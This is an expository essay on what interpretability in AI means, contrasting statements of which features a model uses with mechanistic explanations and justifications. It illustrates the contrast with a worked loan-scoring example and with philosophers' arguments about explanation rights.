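# Interpretability as a statement of which features an algorithm uses and how

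## Three questions to ask about an algorithm's decision

In artificial intelligence, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a computer system arrives at its outputs. The subject has grown because organisations now use such systems to help decide who gets a job, a loan or parole, and because many of these systems follow rules that nobody wrote out. *What is Interpretability?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's AI research institute HAI, counts "understanding which inputs influenced the output and why" as part of interpretability.

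That is a fairly modest kind of understanding. A person can know that a lender's program counts missed payments against applicants without being able to follow the program's arithmetic or having a view on whether missed payments ought to count. Much of the writing on explainable AI (XAI), the research field that tries to make such systems understandable, uses "interpretability" for this intermediate sort of explanation. Other writing uses the word for something more demanding, or for something else entirely.

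### Models, features and opacity

A model is a function that turns an input into an output, such as a score, a class ("spam") or a text. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that determine what the function does with x. The input consists of features, which are measurable properties of the case, such as an applicant's income or the number of payments she has missed.

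In traditional software a programmer chooses the rules, but in machine learning the programmer chooses only the general form of the function and a procedure for adjusting its parameters. A computer then runs that procedure on data, which is called training. The data are usually past cases with known answers, such as old loans with a record of whether each borrower repaid, and the procedure adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs are close to those answers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the builders therefore "specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

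Many current models are neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the results and passes the total on, often after replacing a negative total with zero. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. A large network has billions of parameters. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, point out that even scientists who know all the parameters of a deep network cannot easily match the activity of its units to features that people recognise in the data.

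A model can be opaque, or a "black box", for more than one reason. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a model whose workings the observer does not know or cannot access from one whose workings are available but too complex to follow. A court order could make a bank disclose a secret formula, but it would not make a billion published parameters readable. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) also treats opacity as relative to the person, so a model may be opaque to its own developers, only to experts in the field where it is applied, or only to its ordinary users.

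### A refused loan

Suppose that a lender's model receives two features of each applicant. M is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment on an earlier debt, and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the applicant's credit history is shorter than three years, and 0 otherwise. The model's output is a risk score:

score = 10 + 20M + 10S + 30MS

The last term contains the product of M and S, so it adds 30 points only when both are 1. The lender refuses everyone who scores 40 or more. Two yes-or-no features give four possible cases.

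| Missed payment (M) | Short history (S) | Score | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | accept |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | accept |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | accept |
| 1 | 1 | 70 | refuse |

One applicant has both a missed payment and a short history. She scores 70, the lender refuses her, and she asks why. In some countries the law requires the lender to give her some explanation. Zhong (2026) begins *GFGE* with a similar case, and observes that such a person wants to know why the lender decided as it did, whether the decision was fair and what she could change. Her "why" is ambiguous, and a good answer to one reading of it can leave the others unanswered.

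**How did the model compute her score?** Suppose the model is a small neural network with one hidden unit and one output unit. The hidden unit adds M and S, subtracts 1, and passes on the result if it is positive and 0 if it is not. It therefore passes on 1 when both features are present (M and S are both 1) and 0 in the three other cases. The output unit multiplies M by 20, S by 10 and the hidden unit's value by 30, then adds the results to a constant 10. For this applicant, the hidden unit gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the output is 10 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 70. An account like this, which describes the internal parts, what each computes and how together they produce the output, is a mechanistic explanation.

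**Which features did the model use, and how?** It used her missed payment and her short history. Separately, they would add 20 and 10 points to her score, but together they add 60. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The separate effects alone would have brought her to exactly 40, which is already a refusal, and the interaction puts her far above that threshold. This answer is a *feature statement*, a description in ordinary terms of which features a model uses and how they affect its output. It does not mention the hidden unit.

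**What reason is there to refuse someone like her?** A reason would be something that counts in favour of refusing, for example that people with both features fail to repay so often that the loan would probably leave her and the lender worse off. The arithmetic and the feature statement don't give a reason, because the 60-point increase in the score is only a fact about the model. The network would produce a 70 even if the claim about repayment were false, or were true in general but irrelevant to her case because the "missed" payment was her old bank's mistake.

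Researchers have drawn this last distinction in several ways. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), by Leilani Gilpin and colleagues, separates "why" questions about an algorithm from "why-should" questions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Tim Miller, reserves the word "justification" for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made.

### Where a feature statement stands

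The feature statement is less detailed than the mechanism, so it is partly right to place it between the mechanism and the reason. A second network shows how much detail it leaves out. This network's hidden unit computes 1 − M − S, again with 0 in place of any negative result, so it fires only for applicants with neither problem. The output is −20 + 50M + 40S plus 30 times the hidden unit's value. The four scores are 10, 30, 20 and 70, exactly as before. Almost everything in the mechanistic explanation has changed, but the feature statement is the same word for word. Someone who knows the mechanism of either network can work out the feature statement, but someone who knows only the feature statement cannot tell which network the lender runs.

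The feature statement describes what the model does with her features, while a reason supports treating her this way. Describing the network in more or less detail will therefore never produce a reason. A loan officer could give a good one without having heard of hidden units, and could have done so before the lender owned a model.

In a feature statement, "how" means whether a feature raises or lowers the score, by roughly how much, and in combination with which other features. A mechanistic explanation describes how the network processes the feature to produce that effect. Barez and colleagues draw this distinction when they discuss input attribution, a family of methods that assign each input feature a measure of its influence on the output. They write that these methods indicate which features matter for a prediction, but not necessarily how the model processes them.

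"Feature" also has two meanings. It can mean an input to the algorithm, but people who study the insides of networks use it for properties that a network represents internally, which they find by examining the activity of its units. The lender's first network represents one such property, "missed payment and short history at once", which is not one of its inputs. Where the difference matters, it helps to call the two kinds input features and internal features.

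Feature statements also vary in how much they include. "Your missed payment and your short history" only names the features. "Both counted against you" adds the direction of their effect, and "more together than separately" adds the interaction. The table of four scores describes everything this model does, but a model with thirty yes-or-no features would need a table of more than a billion rows. Anyone who describes a realistic model in ordinary terms therefore has to choose what to leave out.

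### What people mean by "interpretability"

The ability to give a feature statement has no settled name. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, describes "terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term. Part of the problem is that few authors define their aims. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer set questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that only 11% formally defined their explanatory aims. The figure is approximate, since the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers, but a modest error rate would still leave these papers in the minority.

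Among writers who distinguish the terms, Moshkovitz and colleagues call a model "interpretable" if people designed it to be simple enough to follow. They use "explainability" for post hoc methods, which produce explanations of an already trained model. By their definition, the lender's formula is interpretable, and even a good explanation of a giant network would not make the network interpretable. Other writers call an explanation interpretable if the person who receives it can understand it.

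Many people do not distinguish between the two words. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes between them but then uses them "loosely and interchangeably", which it calls common practice. Miller equates them. Beisbart and Räz treat them together because neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on a systematic distinction.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes explainability from interpretability by audience. Explainability is explanation for ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to understand a diagnosis, while interpretability in the narrower sense is explanation for theorists and is often highly technical. By this distinction, the refused applicant's feature statement would count as explainability. It would also count under a definition quoted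 in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), which calls an algorithm explainable if one can identify the input properties responsible for an output and answer "what-if" questions. *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, a page from the French telecoms company Orange, takes a similar definition from an international standard on AI terminology, in which explainability means expressing the important factors behind a system's results in a way people can understand. Both definitions come very close to describing a feature statement, though they call it explainability rather than interpretability.

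In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski (2021) argues from experimental psychology that explanation and interpretation are separate mental processes. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output. An interpretation gives the output's meaning in relation to the system's purpose and the user's goals and values. In his example of a dashboard warning light, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

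Broniatowski also gives the example of a refused rental application, which closely resembles the loan. The explanation is that putting the applicant's data into the model's equation gives a result below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and is therefore a risk to the landlord, which also suggests what the applicant could do about it. This interpretation mentions a feature, as a feature statement would, but it also connects the feature to what the landlord wants the system for. Gambhir and colleagues, writing for physicists, use the words almost the other way round. For them, interpretability concerns a model's structure and inner workings, and explainability concerns the link between the model and existing scientific knowledge.

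The computer scientist Zachary Lipton concluded that the word "interpretability" has no single meaning, so any definition is partly a convention. From here on, it means that someone can give a feature statement, which is an account, in terms a person can follow, of which features a model uses and how. This is narrower than the glossary entry in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which covers human understanding of a model's "inner workings" generally, but it fits what practitioners mostly try to produce. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods and found that 70.6% used feature attribution, the family of methods that assign influence to features, making it the most popular class of method.

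### The whole model or one applicant

A feature statement is global if it describes a model's behaviour over all cases, and local if it concerns a single output. A draft of the ISO/IEC specification includes an example of a global explanation, which is a list of the rules or features that determine a model's outputs. Local explanations can be much less complete. Mittelstadt notes that nobody has to retrace every step behind an output, and that naming a single decisive feature value can be enough.

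A global statement about the lender's model would be "A missed payment adds 20 points, a short history adds 10, and the two together add a further 30." A local statement for the refused applicant would be "You scored 70 because you have both a missed payment and a short history. You would have scored 20 without the missed payment, or 30 with a longer history, and we would have accepted you in either case." Each of her two features is a difference maker, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it.

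The numbers in the two statements do not match in any simple way. Removing the missed payment lowers her score by 50 points, but it lowers the score of an applicant with a long history by only 20. If the lender told her that a missed payment adds 20 points, it would be giving her a figure that applies to other people. Her short history adds 40 points to her score, but it would add only 10 for someone who has never missed a payment. Her two differences, 50 and 40, add up to 90, although her score is only 60 points above the starting value of 10, because each difference includes the same joint 30 points. Anyone who wants to give her a single figure for the missed payment has to decide how much of that 30 to assign to it, and the formula does not determine that share.

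## The case for saying which features are used and how

A feature statement doesn't describe the algorithm's internal workings or give a reason for the decision, so anyone who defends it has to say why people should accept it anyway. The defence begins with what explanation methods can provide, then turns to what people need when they judge a decision or try to respond to one.

### A user's questions about a spam filter

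In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) criticize a common argument in the explainable AI literature. Researchers point out that a model lacks some quality, such as explainability, offer a method that supplies it, and suggest that people will then trust the model. Renftle and colleagues object that an explanation may fail to convince anyone, and that people can come to trust a technical system because of its record or who recommends it. They set trust aside and ask which questions a curious user could put to a model, and which of those existing methods help to answer.

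Their user is Alice, who has no special knowledge of computer science and whose email program has just classified a message as spam. They go through seven questions she might reasonably ask.

| Alice's question | What explanation methods offer |
|---|---|
| Why did the filter classify this message as spam? | No answer, because a full one would describe how people built and trained the filter |
| How does the filter distinguish spam from other email? | An answer |
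| What separates spam from other email in the training data? | At most a by-product of explaining the filter |
| How does the filter work? | No answer, because this too depends on the training procedure |
| Does it work like my old filter? | A trivial answer, since two complex models hardly ever work alike |
| Why does it disagree with me? | A trivial answer, since a person and a complex model rarely classify in the same way |
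| What makes an email spam? | No answer, because the methods explain models and this is a question about the world |

The first row is debatable, because Renftle and colleagues read "Why this message?" as a request for the filter's history, while Alice may only want to know which words in the message made the difference. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, shows how such a question can be narrowed in steps, from "Why did this person get this prediction?" to "Why this prediction and not the other one?" and then to "Which inputs close to hers would have got the other one?" Existing methods address the last question. An answer to it still describes how the model treats features, though only for inputs close to a single case, so the conclusion largely stands.

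In general terms, the remaining question is how to represent a model as "a simple function that uses interpreted attributes". An answer to this question is a feature statement. An interpreted attribute is a feature that people can understand and talk about, such as the sender's domain or the presence of a word. A technical attribute exists only in the computer's representation of the email. Whether an attribute counts as interpreted depends on the person. A sender's IP address means something to a mail server's administrator but very little to Alice.

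### Translation and approximation

Renftle and colleagues find two difficulties in giving such an answer. The first is translating technical attributes into interpreted ones. This is trivial if the filter receives each email as a single bit, which is 1 exactly when the message contains the word "money". It is harder if the filter relies on a number that a statistical procedure has extracted from a long numerical encoding of the email. That number may correlate with the presence of "money", but someone has to check. It may also match no word that people use to describe emails, in which case no translation exists.

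The other difficulty is approximation, which means finding a simple function whose outputs stay close to the model's. The basic method is to feed the model many inputs, record its outputs, and train a simpler model to reproduce them. The simpler model is called a *surrogate*, and how accurately it imitates the original is called its *fidelity*. Simpler surrogates generally have lower fidelity, so someone has to decide how to balance simplicity against fidelity.

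The lender's formula from the previous section shows what can go wrong. Its score is 10 + 20M + 10S + 30MS, where M stands for a missed payment and S for a short credit history. Suppose the lender wants something simpler, without the interaction. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the function of this form with the smallest average squared error is

score ≈ 2.5 + 35M + 25S

The surrogate gives scores of 2.5, 37.5, 27.5 and 62.5 where the model gives 10, 30, 20 and 70. Every score is off by 7.5 points, but in both sets only the last reaches the lender's threshold of 40, so the surrogate reproduces all four decisions. Someone who relied on it would predict every decision correctly but wrongly believe that a missed payment adds 35 points to anybody's score. In the model, it adds 20 or 50, depending on the applicant.

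Translation and approximation often have to happen together. An image classifier receives colour values for thousands of pixels, and any approximation written in terms of raw pixels will be either inaccurate or almost as complex as the classifier. But much of that complexity goes into working out which shapes and objects are present, and a person who already thinks in those terms doesn't need that part explained. A better approach is to translate the pixels into shapes and objects first, then approximate what the classifier does with them. Renftle and colleagues call this joint task an open challenge, and warn that there may be no accurate simple function, or several that fit equally well.

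### What "how" can cover

The "how" in a feature statement can cover more than direction, size and interactions, and even direction and size need care.

The same feature can raise one applicant's score and lower another's. If the last term of the formula were −30MS, a short history would add 10 points for an applicant with a clean record and subtract 20 for one with a missed payment. Telling applicants that "a short history counts against you" would then be false for those with clean records.

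The size of a feature's effect is hard to state because it depends on the comparison and the unit. For an applicant with a long history, a missed payment raises the score from 10 to 30 but doesn't change the decision. Whether that counts as a large effect or no effect depends on whether someone cares about the score or only about getting the loan.

When a feature can take many values, its effect also has a shape. It may follow a straight line, level off or reverse. The length of a credit history enters the lender's model only through S, so the score is flat up to three years, drops at that point and is flat again afterwards. An applicant with a history of two years and eleven months is treated the same as one with a history of a month. "The longer your history, the lower your score" gets the direction right but wrongly implies a gradual decline, which could mislead an applicant who is deciding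 when to apply. She needs to know about both the three-year threshold on the input and the 40-point threshold on the output.

Statements also differ in which cases they cover. "A missed payment alone never leads to a refusal" is true of everyone, whereas the refused applicant's 50-point figure is true only of people who share her short history.

A complete feature statement for the lender might read:

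> The model uses two facts about an applicant: whether she has missed a payment on an earlier debt, and whether her credit history is shorter than three years. With neither, the score is 10. A missed payment alone raises it to 30, a short history alone raises it to 20, and both together raise it to 70. Further missed payments don't change the score, and neither does how far the history is above or below three years. We refuse applicants who score 40 or more, who are exactly those with both a missed payment and a short history.

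Anyone who has read this statement can work out any applicant's score. It still omits the hidden unit, so it fits both of the networks in the previous section equally well. It also leaves out which old loans the lender used for training, whether people with both features do fail to repay, whether the record of this applicant's missed payment is correct, and who tends to have a short history. If young people and recent immigrants do, the rule will disadvantage them more than others, but the statement would be the same. The refused applicant may most want to know some of these things, but none of them is a fact about which features the model uses or how it uses them.

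### Agreement between a model and its user

A formal definition makes it possible to say when a statement of this sort has succeeded. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose that a model is interpretable to a user if the two of them reach the same results from the same inputs. Let m be the model, and let h be the user's own way of working out an answer. Let τ be a translation that turns the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user, by way of that translation, if for every input x

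τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

On the left, the model computes its output and someone translates it, while on the right, someone translates the input and the user works out the answer herself. The paper's name for agreement between the two results is *inference equivariance*.

Suppose the refused applicant has learned the rule "both features, refuse; otherwise, accept". For her own case, x = (1, 1), the model computes 70, which translates as "refuse". By the other route, (1, 1) translates as "missed payment, short history", and her rule also gives "refuse". The two routes agree in the other three cases too. If she believed instead that the lender refuses everyone with a missed payment, she would be wrong about applicants with a missed payment and a long history, and right about the rest. The definition allows for this because it treats interpretability as a matter of degree and as relative to a user.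 It also covers both of Renftle and colleagues' difficulties, because τ is the translation and an approximation is good to the extent that h agrees with m.

The words "for every input" include combinations of features that have never come up. Agreement on all of these inputs separates the features a model uses from those that merely accompany them. Suppose the applicants with short histories in the lender's files are exactly those under 25. A user who thought the model used age would predict every past decision correctly, but she would be wrong about the first forty-year-old with a missed payment and a short history.

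Nobody can check every input of a realistic model. Even a ten-by-ten image of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. The paper wrongly says this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is some fifty orders of magnitude larger. The proposed remedy is to check agreement on a smaller set of *concepts*, such as "red" or "round". This works if translating inputs into concepts preserves everything that matters for the output, and if the concepts mean the same thing in the model as they do to the user. A surrogate makes this harder because it requires two agreements, one between the surrogate and the model and another between the user and the surrogate.

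Several of the same researchers have since decided that agreement alone is too weak. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) call the ability to predict a model's output "essential (but not enough)", and add conditions on how the model compresses its input, on shared meanings and on the model's form. To illustrate the condition on form, they imagine a student who can think only in weighted sums. She cannot follow a model whose output depends on whether exactly one of two features is present, but a researcher who can also think in terms of max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) can. That expression is also the hidden unit in the lender's first network. The student could never get the lender's scores right, although the surrogate above, a weighted sum, would give her all the decisions.

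*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), the most recent version of the programme, states the requirement on form in terms of human limits, since nobody can use a rule with a thousand conditions, even if it is well defined. Language models built to satisfy the paper's conditions matched the performance of equivalent opaque ones. The paper concludes that the commonly supposed trade-off between how easily people can follow a model and how well it predicts comes from how people design models.

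### Why an incomplete explanation can be enough

An explanation can agree with a model's outputs without describing the model's internal workings. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli argues that this omission usually does no harm when the purpose is to assess whether an automated decision is justified.

He first separates three aims that people have for explanations. Completeness means showing how the system's parts operate. Realism means being faithful to how the system computes its predictions. Interpretability, in his usage, means that the person subject to the decision can understand the explanation. The usual view is that an interpretable explanation should be backed by a more complete and realistic one.

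Some systems are too complex for a person to understand by following their calculations. Zerilli calls a system *fathomable* if a person can grasp all of it and work through every calculation, as with a lender's formula. A long list of rules is only *intelligible*, because a person can inspect each part but cannot hold them all in mind. A deep neural network is only *tractable*, because its calculations are exact and can in principle be inspected, but nobody can see from them how the inputs lead to the outputs. A printout of all the network's parameters would be complete and realistic, but it would not help an applicant who was refused a loan.

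Zerilli then asks what people need from an explanation in order to judge a decision. He imagines a town council that bans tall buildings. Stating the two or three considerations that weighed with the majority, such as a wish to protect the area's recreational facilities, would be easier and more useful than publishing scans of the members' brains from the weeks before the vote. Such an explanation is short enough to understand. People can also test it, because if those considerations really moved the council, an observer should be able to use them to predict its votes in similar cases. Prediction alone would not be enough, since someone could simulate a system perfectly and still not understand why it behaves as it does.

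Zerilli mostly describes models in terms of "beliefs" and "desires". He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that it makes sense to treat a thing as a rational agent whenever doing so helps to predict it. For example, a network that scores prisoners for parole might "believe" that a serious offence by someone over a certain age means high risk. But Zerilli accepts that explanations that don't mention beliefs or desires do just as well if they are brief and predictive, so a statement of which features an algorithm uses and how can qualify without being translated into those terms.

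One of Zerilli's examples is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Once a person knows this, she can dismiss the network's reasoning, and further detail about its layers would not change her mind. Likewise, a prisoner who learned that a risk tool counted his Hispanic heritage against him could challenge his score on that basis alone. Zerilli points out that in both cases the standard for judging the reasoning comes from outside the explanation, from knowledge of animals or of the law.

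His other argument is parity between machines and people. Machines now do jobs that people used to do, and nobody demands an account of a judge's neurons. Since the human brain is also merely tractable, it would be odd to ask for much more from a network in the same job without a special reason. He uses the same comparison to set a standard of accuracy, which is that an explanation of a model should predict its behaviour at least as well as people's stated reasons predict theirs. This is the least convincing part of the argument. Zerilli concedes that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's reasons reflect their motives, and without a known threshold it is hard to see how any explanation could fail the test. People may also accept thin explanations from one another because nothing better is available, which would be a poor reason to accept them from a machine that engineers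 can inspect.

Zerilli tolerates more idealisation in explanations than a defender of feature statements should. He considers a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race, and imagines explaining its scores by citing race. He calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. But it is false as a statement of which features the model uses. A prisoner who believed it would accuse the tool's makers of feeding race into the model, which they could truthfully deny. The prisoner would not make the better complaint that age and criminal history act as stand-ins for race.

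He says that more depth is sometimes necessary. The clearest case is when an explanation fails to predict. This can happen when many features contribute about equally, because any list short enough to read will be inaccurate. He also suggests that people should expect deeper explanations of very simple systems, whose workings least resemble a decision, and that engineers need deeper explanations to repair or improve a system.

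The hardest case is a true feature statement that nobody can interpret. In one medical model, having asthma raised a patient's predicted chance of recovering from pneumonia. The likely cause is that hospitals treat patients with asthma more aggressively, and a doctor who didn't know this might conclude that they need less care. Examining the model further would not have helped much, because the missing fact was about hospitals. Zerilli thinks that when no such fact is available, even a detailed account of the system may leave a reviewer unable to judge it.

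Räz cautions that facts about a model's inner workings may be necessary to explain the output that people affected by a decision care about, even though those people may not want the workings themselves explained. This qualifies the common claim that they have no interest in a model's inner workings.

### Two features against 137

Zerilli uses a study of COMPAS to show that a short description of a complicated tool can be enough to predict its output. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, its input comes from 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents have been to jail, and its output is a score from 1 to 10. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple linear predictor with only two features, age and the total number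 of previous convictions, was "nearly equivalent" to COMPAS. Zerilli takes this to mean that someone could predict the tool's output from those two facts.

Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that the two-feature model matched COMPAS in accuracy and bias. Accuracy here means success at predicting who will reoffend, not what COMPAS will predict, so equal accuracy doesn't show that the two models classify the same people the same way. Suppose two tools each classify 65 of 100 defendants correctly. They agree about everyone if they make the same 35 mistakes, but they disagree about 70 people if none of their mistakes overlap.

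*The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a replication study, reports an accuracy of 65% for COMPAS, 68% for the researchers' own statistical model and 64% for human participants who received feedback after each answer. These figures are close, but we can't infer from them that the participants' judgements and COMPAS's scores depend on the same features.

To support Zerilli's point, someone would have to train a two-feature surrogate on COMPAS's own scores and report its fidelity. Outsiders can't look up the answer because COMPAS is proprietary, and *Psychological AI* notes that the public doesn't even know whether its formula is linear. In a footnote, Zerilli says he only wants to show that a small set of "beliefs" can give real predictive insight. That may well be true, and his argument doesn't depend on COMPAS, but without the example he has much less evidence that short descriptions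 can predict the outputs of complicated tools in actual use.

### What people need in order to speak up for themselves

Zerilli is concerned with judging a decision after someone has made it. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from the fact that people also have to live under decision-makers. One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate its schoolteachers. The city used the model's results in deciding whom to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain those results.

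In her view, such teachers lack the means of *informed self-advocacy*, a group of abilities that includes representing one's interests when others are making the rules, planning one's conduct to do well under those rules, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. People have a strong interest in these abilities wherever an institution has power over them that they cannot reasonably avoid. Secret or incomprehensible rules undermine all of these abilities, so she concludes that people have a right to explanation. Other writers doubt that this right exists, but her account of what an explanation is for does not depend on it.

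Much of what she asks for is a global feature statement, in which decision-makers give a high-level description of how inputs relate to outputs. They need not disclose the code or trace how it ran in each case. She thinks this keeps the burden tolerable, because an organisation can go on using a complex model while explaining its decisions by simpler rules. She also thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, and perhaps stricter, since computer scientists already have methods for meeting them with little effort. She thus uses the comparison with people to set a minimum standard for algorithms, whereas Zerilli's parity argument uses it to limit what people may normally demand.

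Her best example is an Australian government program that looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. A seasonal worker therefore seemed to have been earning in fortnights when she had earned nothing, and received a notice for a debt she did not owe. Once public campaigns had made known which feature the program used and how, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notice.

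The refused loan applicant could use the lender's statement in similar ways. She could check the record of the missed payment, wait until her credit history reached three years, or argue publicly that three years is too long. To argue this well, she would need to know why the lender chose three years, so Vredenburgh asks for more than a feature statement. She wants *normative* explanations, which state the rule and the main considerations in its favour. Some employers, for instance, use credit scores to choose among job applicants. An applicant who learns that her credit score counted against her still has no idea what to object to, because she is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one.

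Vredenburgh also wants causal explanations that tell people both what the rule is and what generally brings about the outcome it is meant to reward, such as repaying a loan. Since few people have time to study every institution they deal with, she thinks they should have free access to experts, much as welfare claimants have had caseworkers. She would forbid opaque procedures for decisions that impose serious harms or distribute things people are entitled to, if nobody can tell those people how to conform to the rules. She would accept more abstract explanations for decisions that distribute benefits.

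She insists that explanations must be true to help anyone, but allows that the simpler rules may be only "approximately true" of a complex process. How much approximation is acceptable depends on what people do with the explanation. Suppose the lender publishes the surrogate from earlier, 2.5 + 35M + 25S, and later lowers its threshold from 40 to 35. A woman with one missed payment and a long credit history calculates her score as 37.5 and doesn't apply, although the model would have given her 30 and the lender would have accepted her.

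## The case for explaining the mechanism

The complete feature statement gives the right score for every kind of applicant it covers, so it would have served the woman who relied on the published surrogate. People who want to explain the mechanism object that even this statement describes only what the model does with known kinds of case. Because it leaves out why the model behaves that way, they argue, it is a poor guide to new kinds of case.

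### Parts, activities and organisation

Philosophers of science developed their account of mechanistic explanation mainly by studying biology and neuroscience. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) summarises the idea as explaining why something happens by explaining how. A mechanism has parts whose activities are organised in space and time so that together they produce the behaviour being explained. The heart, for example, has chambers that contract and valves that open and close. Blood moves in one direction because of where the valves sit and the order in which the chambers contract, so a heart with the same parts but its valves reversed would not pump.

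To find a mechanism, scientists split what a system does into smaller tasks (decomposition) and look for the part that performs each task (localisation). They may then build a model from the parts they believe they have found, to see whether it behaves like the original (recomposition). Every part has smaller parts, so they have to stop somewhere. Rabiza writes that practical considerations determine the lowest level, and in practice researchers stop at components that their field considers unproblematic.

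Rabiza argues that neural networks fit this description. In an image classifier, the parts include units, connections and filters. A filter is a small grid of parameters that the network slides across a picture to detect a pattern such as an edge. The activities include sliding the filters, replacing negative totals with zero and merging neighbouring results. The process begins when the network receives an image and ends when it turns its last numbers into a probability for each class.

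Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study networks the way biologists study organisms. They think researchers need to explain the structure that a network acquires in training, not the layers and connections that programmers fix beforehand. They criticize explainable AI for mostly following a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, with a separate method for each audience and question. These methods can show which features influenced an output, or what would have to change for a different one, but together they don't explain how the whole system works. Global methods don't solve this either. A graph of income's average effect on a lender's scores, for example, applies to the whole model but doesn't describe any of its parts.

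### Two networks with the same scores

The lender's first network shows what a mechanistic explanation can add. Its hidden unit uses an operation called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With M for a missed payment and S for a short credit history, this network, which we can call Network A, computes

score = 10 + 20M + 10S + 30·ReLU(M + S − 1)

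Training on the same old loans might instead have produced Network B:

score = 10 + 50M + 10S − 30·ReLU(M − S)

| M | S | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 + 20 + 0 + 0 = 30 | 10 + 50 + 0 − 30 = 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 20 | 10 + 0 + 10 − 0 = 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 70 | 10 + 50 + 10 − 0 = 70 |

The networks agree on all four cases, so one feature statement fits both. Suppose the lender updates its records software, and M then holds the number of missed payments instead of a yes or no. An applicant with two missed payments and a long credit history has M = 2 and S = 0. Network A gives her 10 + 40 + 0 + 30 = 80, and Network B gives her 10 + 100 + 0 − 60 = 50.

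Nobody could have worked this out from the feature statement. Applicants read in it that further missed payments don't change the score, which was true while the lender recorded M as a yes or no but is now false of both networks. The lender's original formula, 10 + 20M + 10S + 30MS, doesn't help much either. It gives 50 for this applicant, which happens to match Network B. For someone with two missed payments and a short history, it gives 120, which matches Network A, but Network B gives 90.

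The mechanism explains the difference. The hidden unit in Network A counts an applicant's problems of any kind beyond the first, so a second missed payment activates it just as a short history would. The hidden unit in Network B measures how far M exceeds S, and the network subtracts 30 points for each point of excess. Both networks would still refuse her at the lender's threshold of 40. A threshold of 60 would have produced the same decisions in the four original cases, but there Network A would refuse her and Network B would accept her.

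With only two inputs, it would be easier for the lender to enter M = 2 and read off the score than to study the network. But Kästner and Crook reply that a realistic system has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so it could still fail unexpectedly however long it is tested.

Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this, and that highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers looked inside the network and found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. A similar weakness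 in an airport weapons scanner would be dangerous.

The example supports their case, but it also supports feature statements. "Writing in the picture can outweigh the appearance of the object" is a feature statement, and anyone who knew it could have predicted the apple trick without knowing about the units. Studying CLIP's internals gave people a reason to believe that statement and to expect it to hold for other objects and words.

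### Four conditions

Many descriptions of a neural network mention its internals without explaining much. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore propose a definition of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. Under their definition, the field seeks explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

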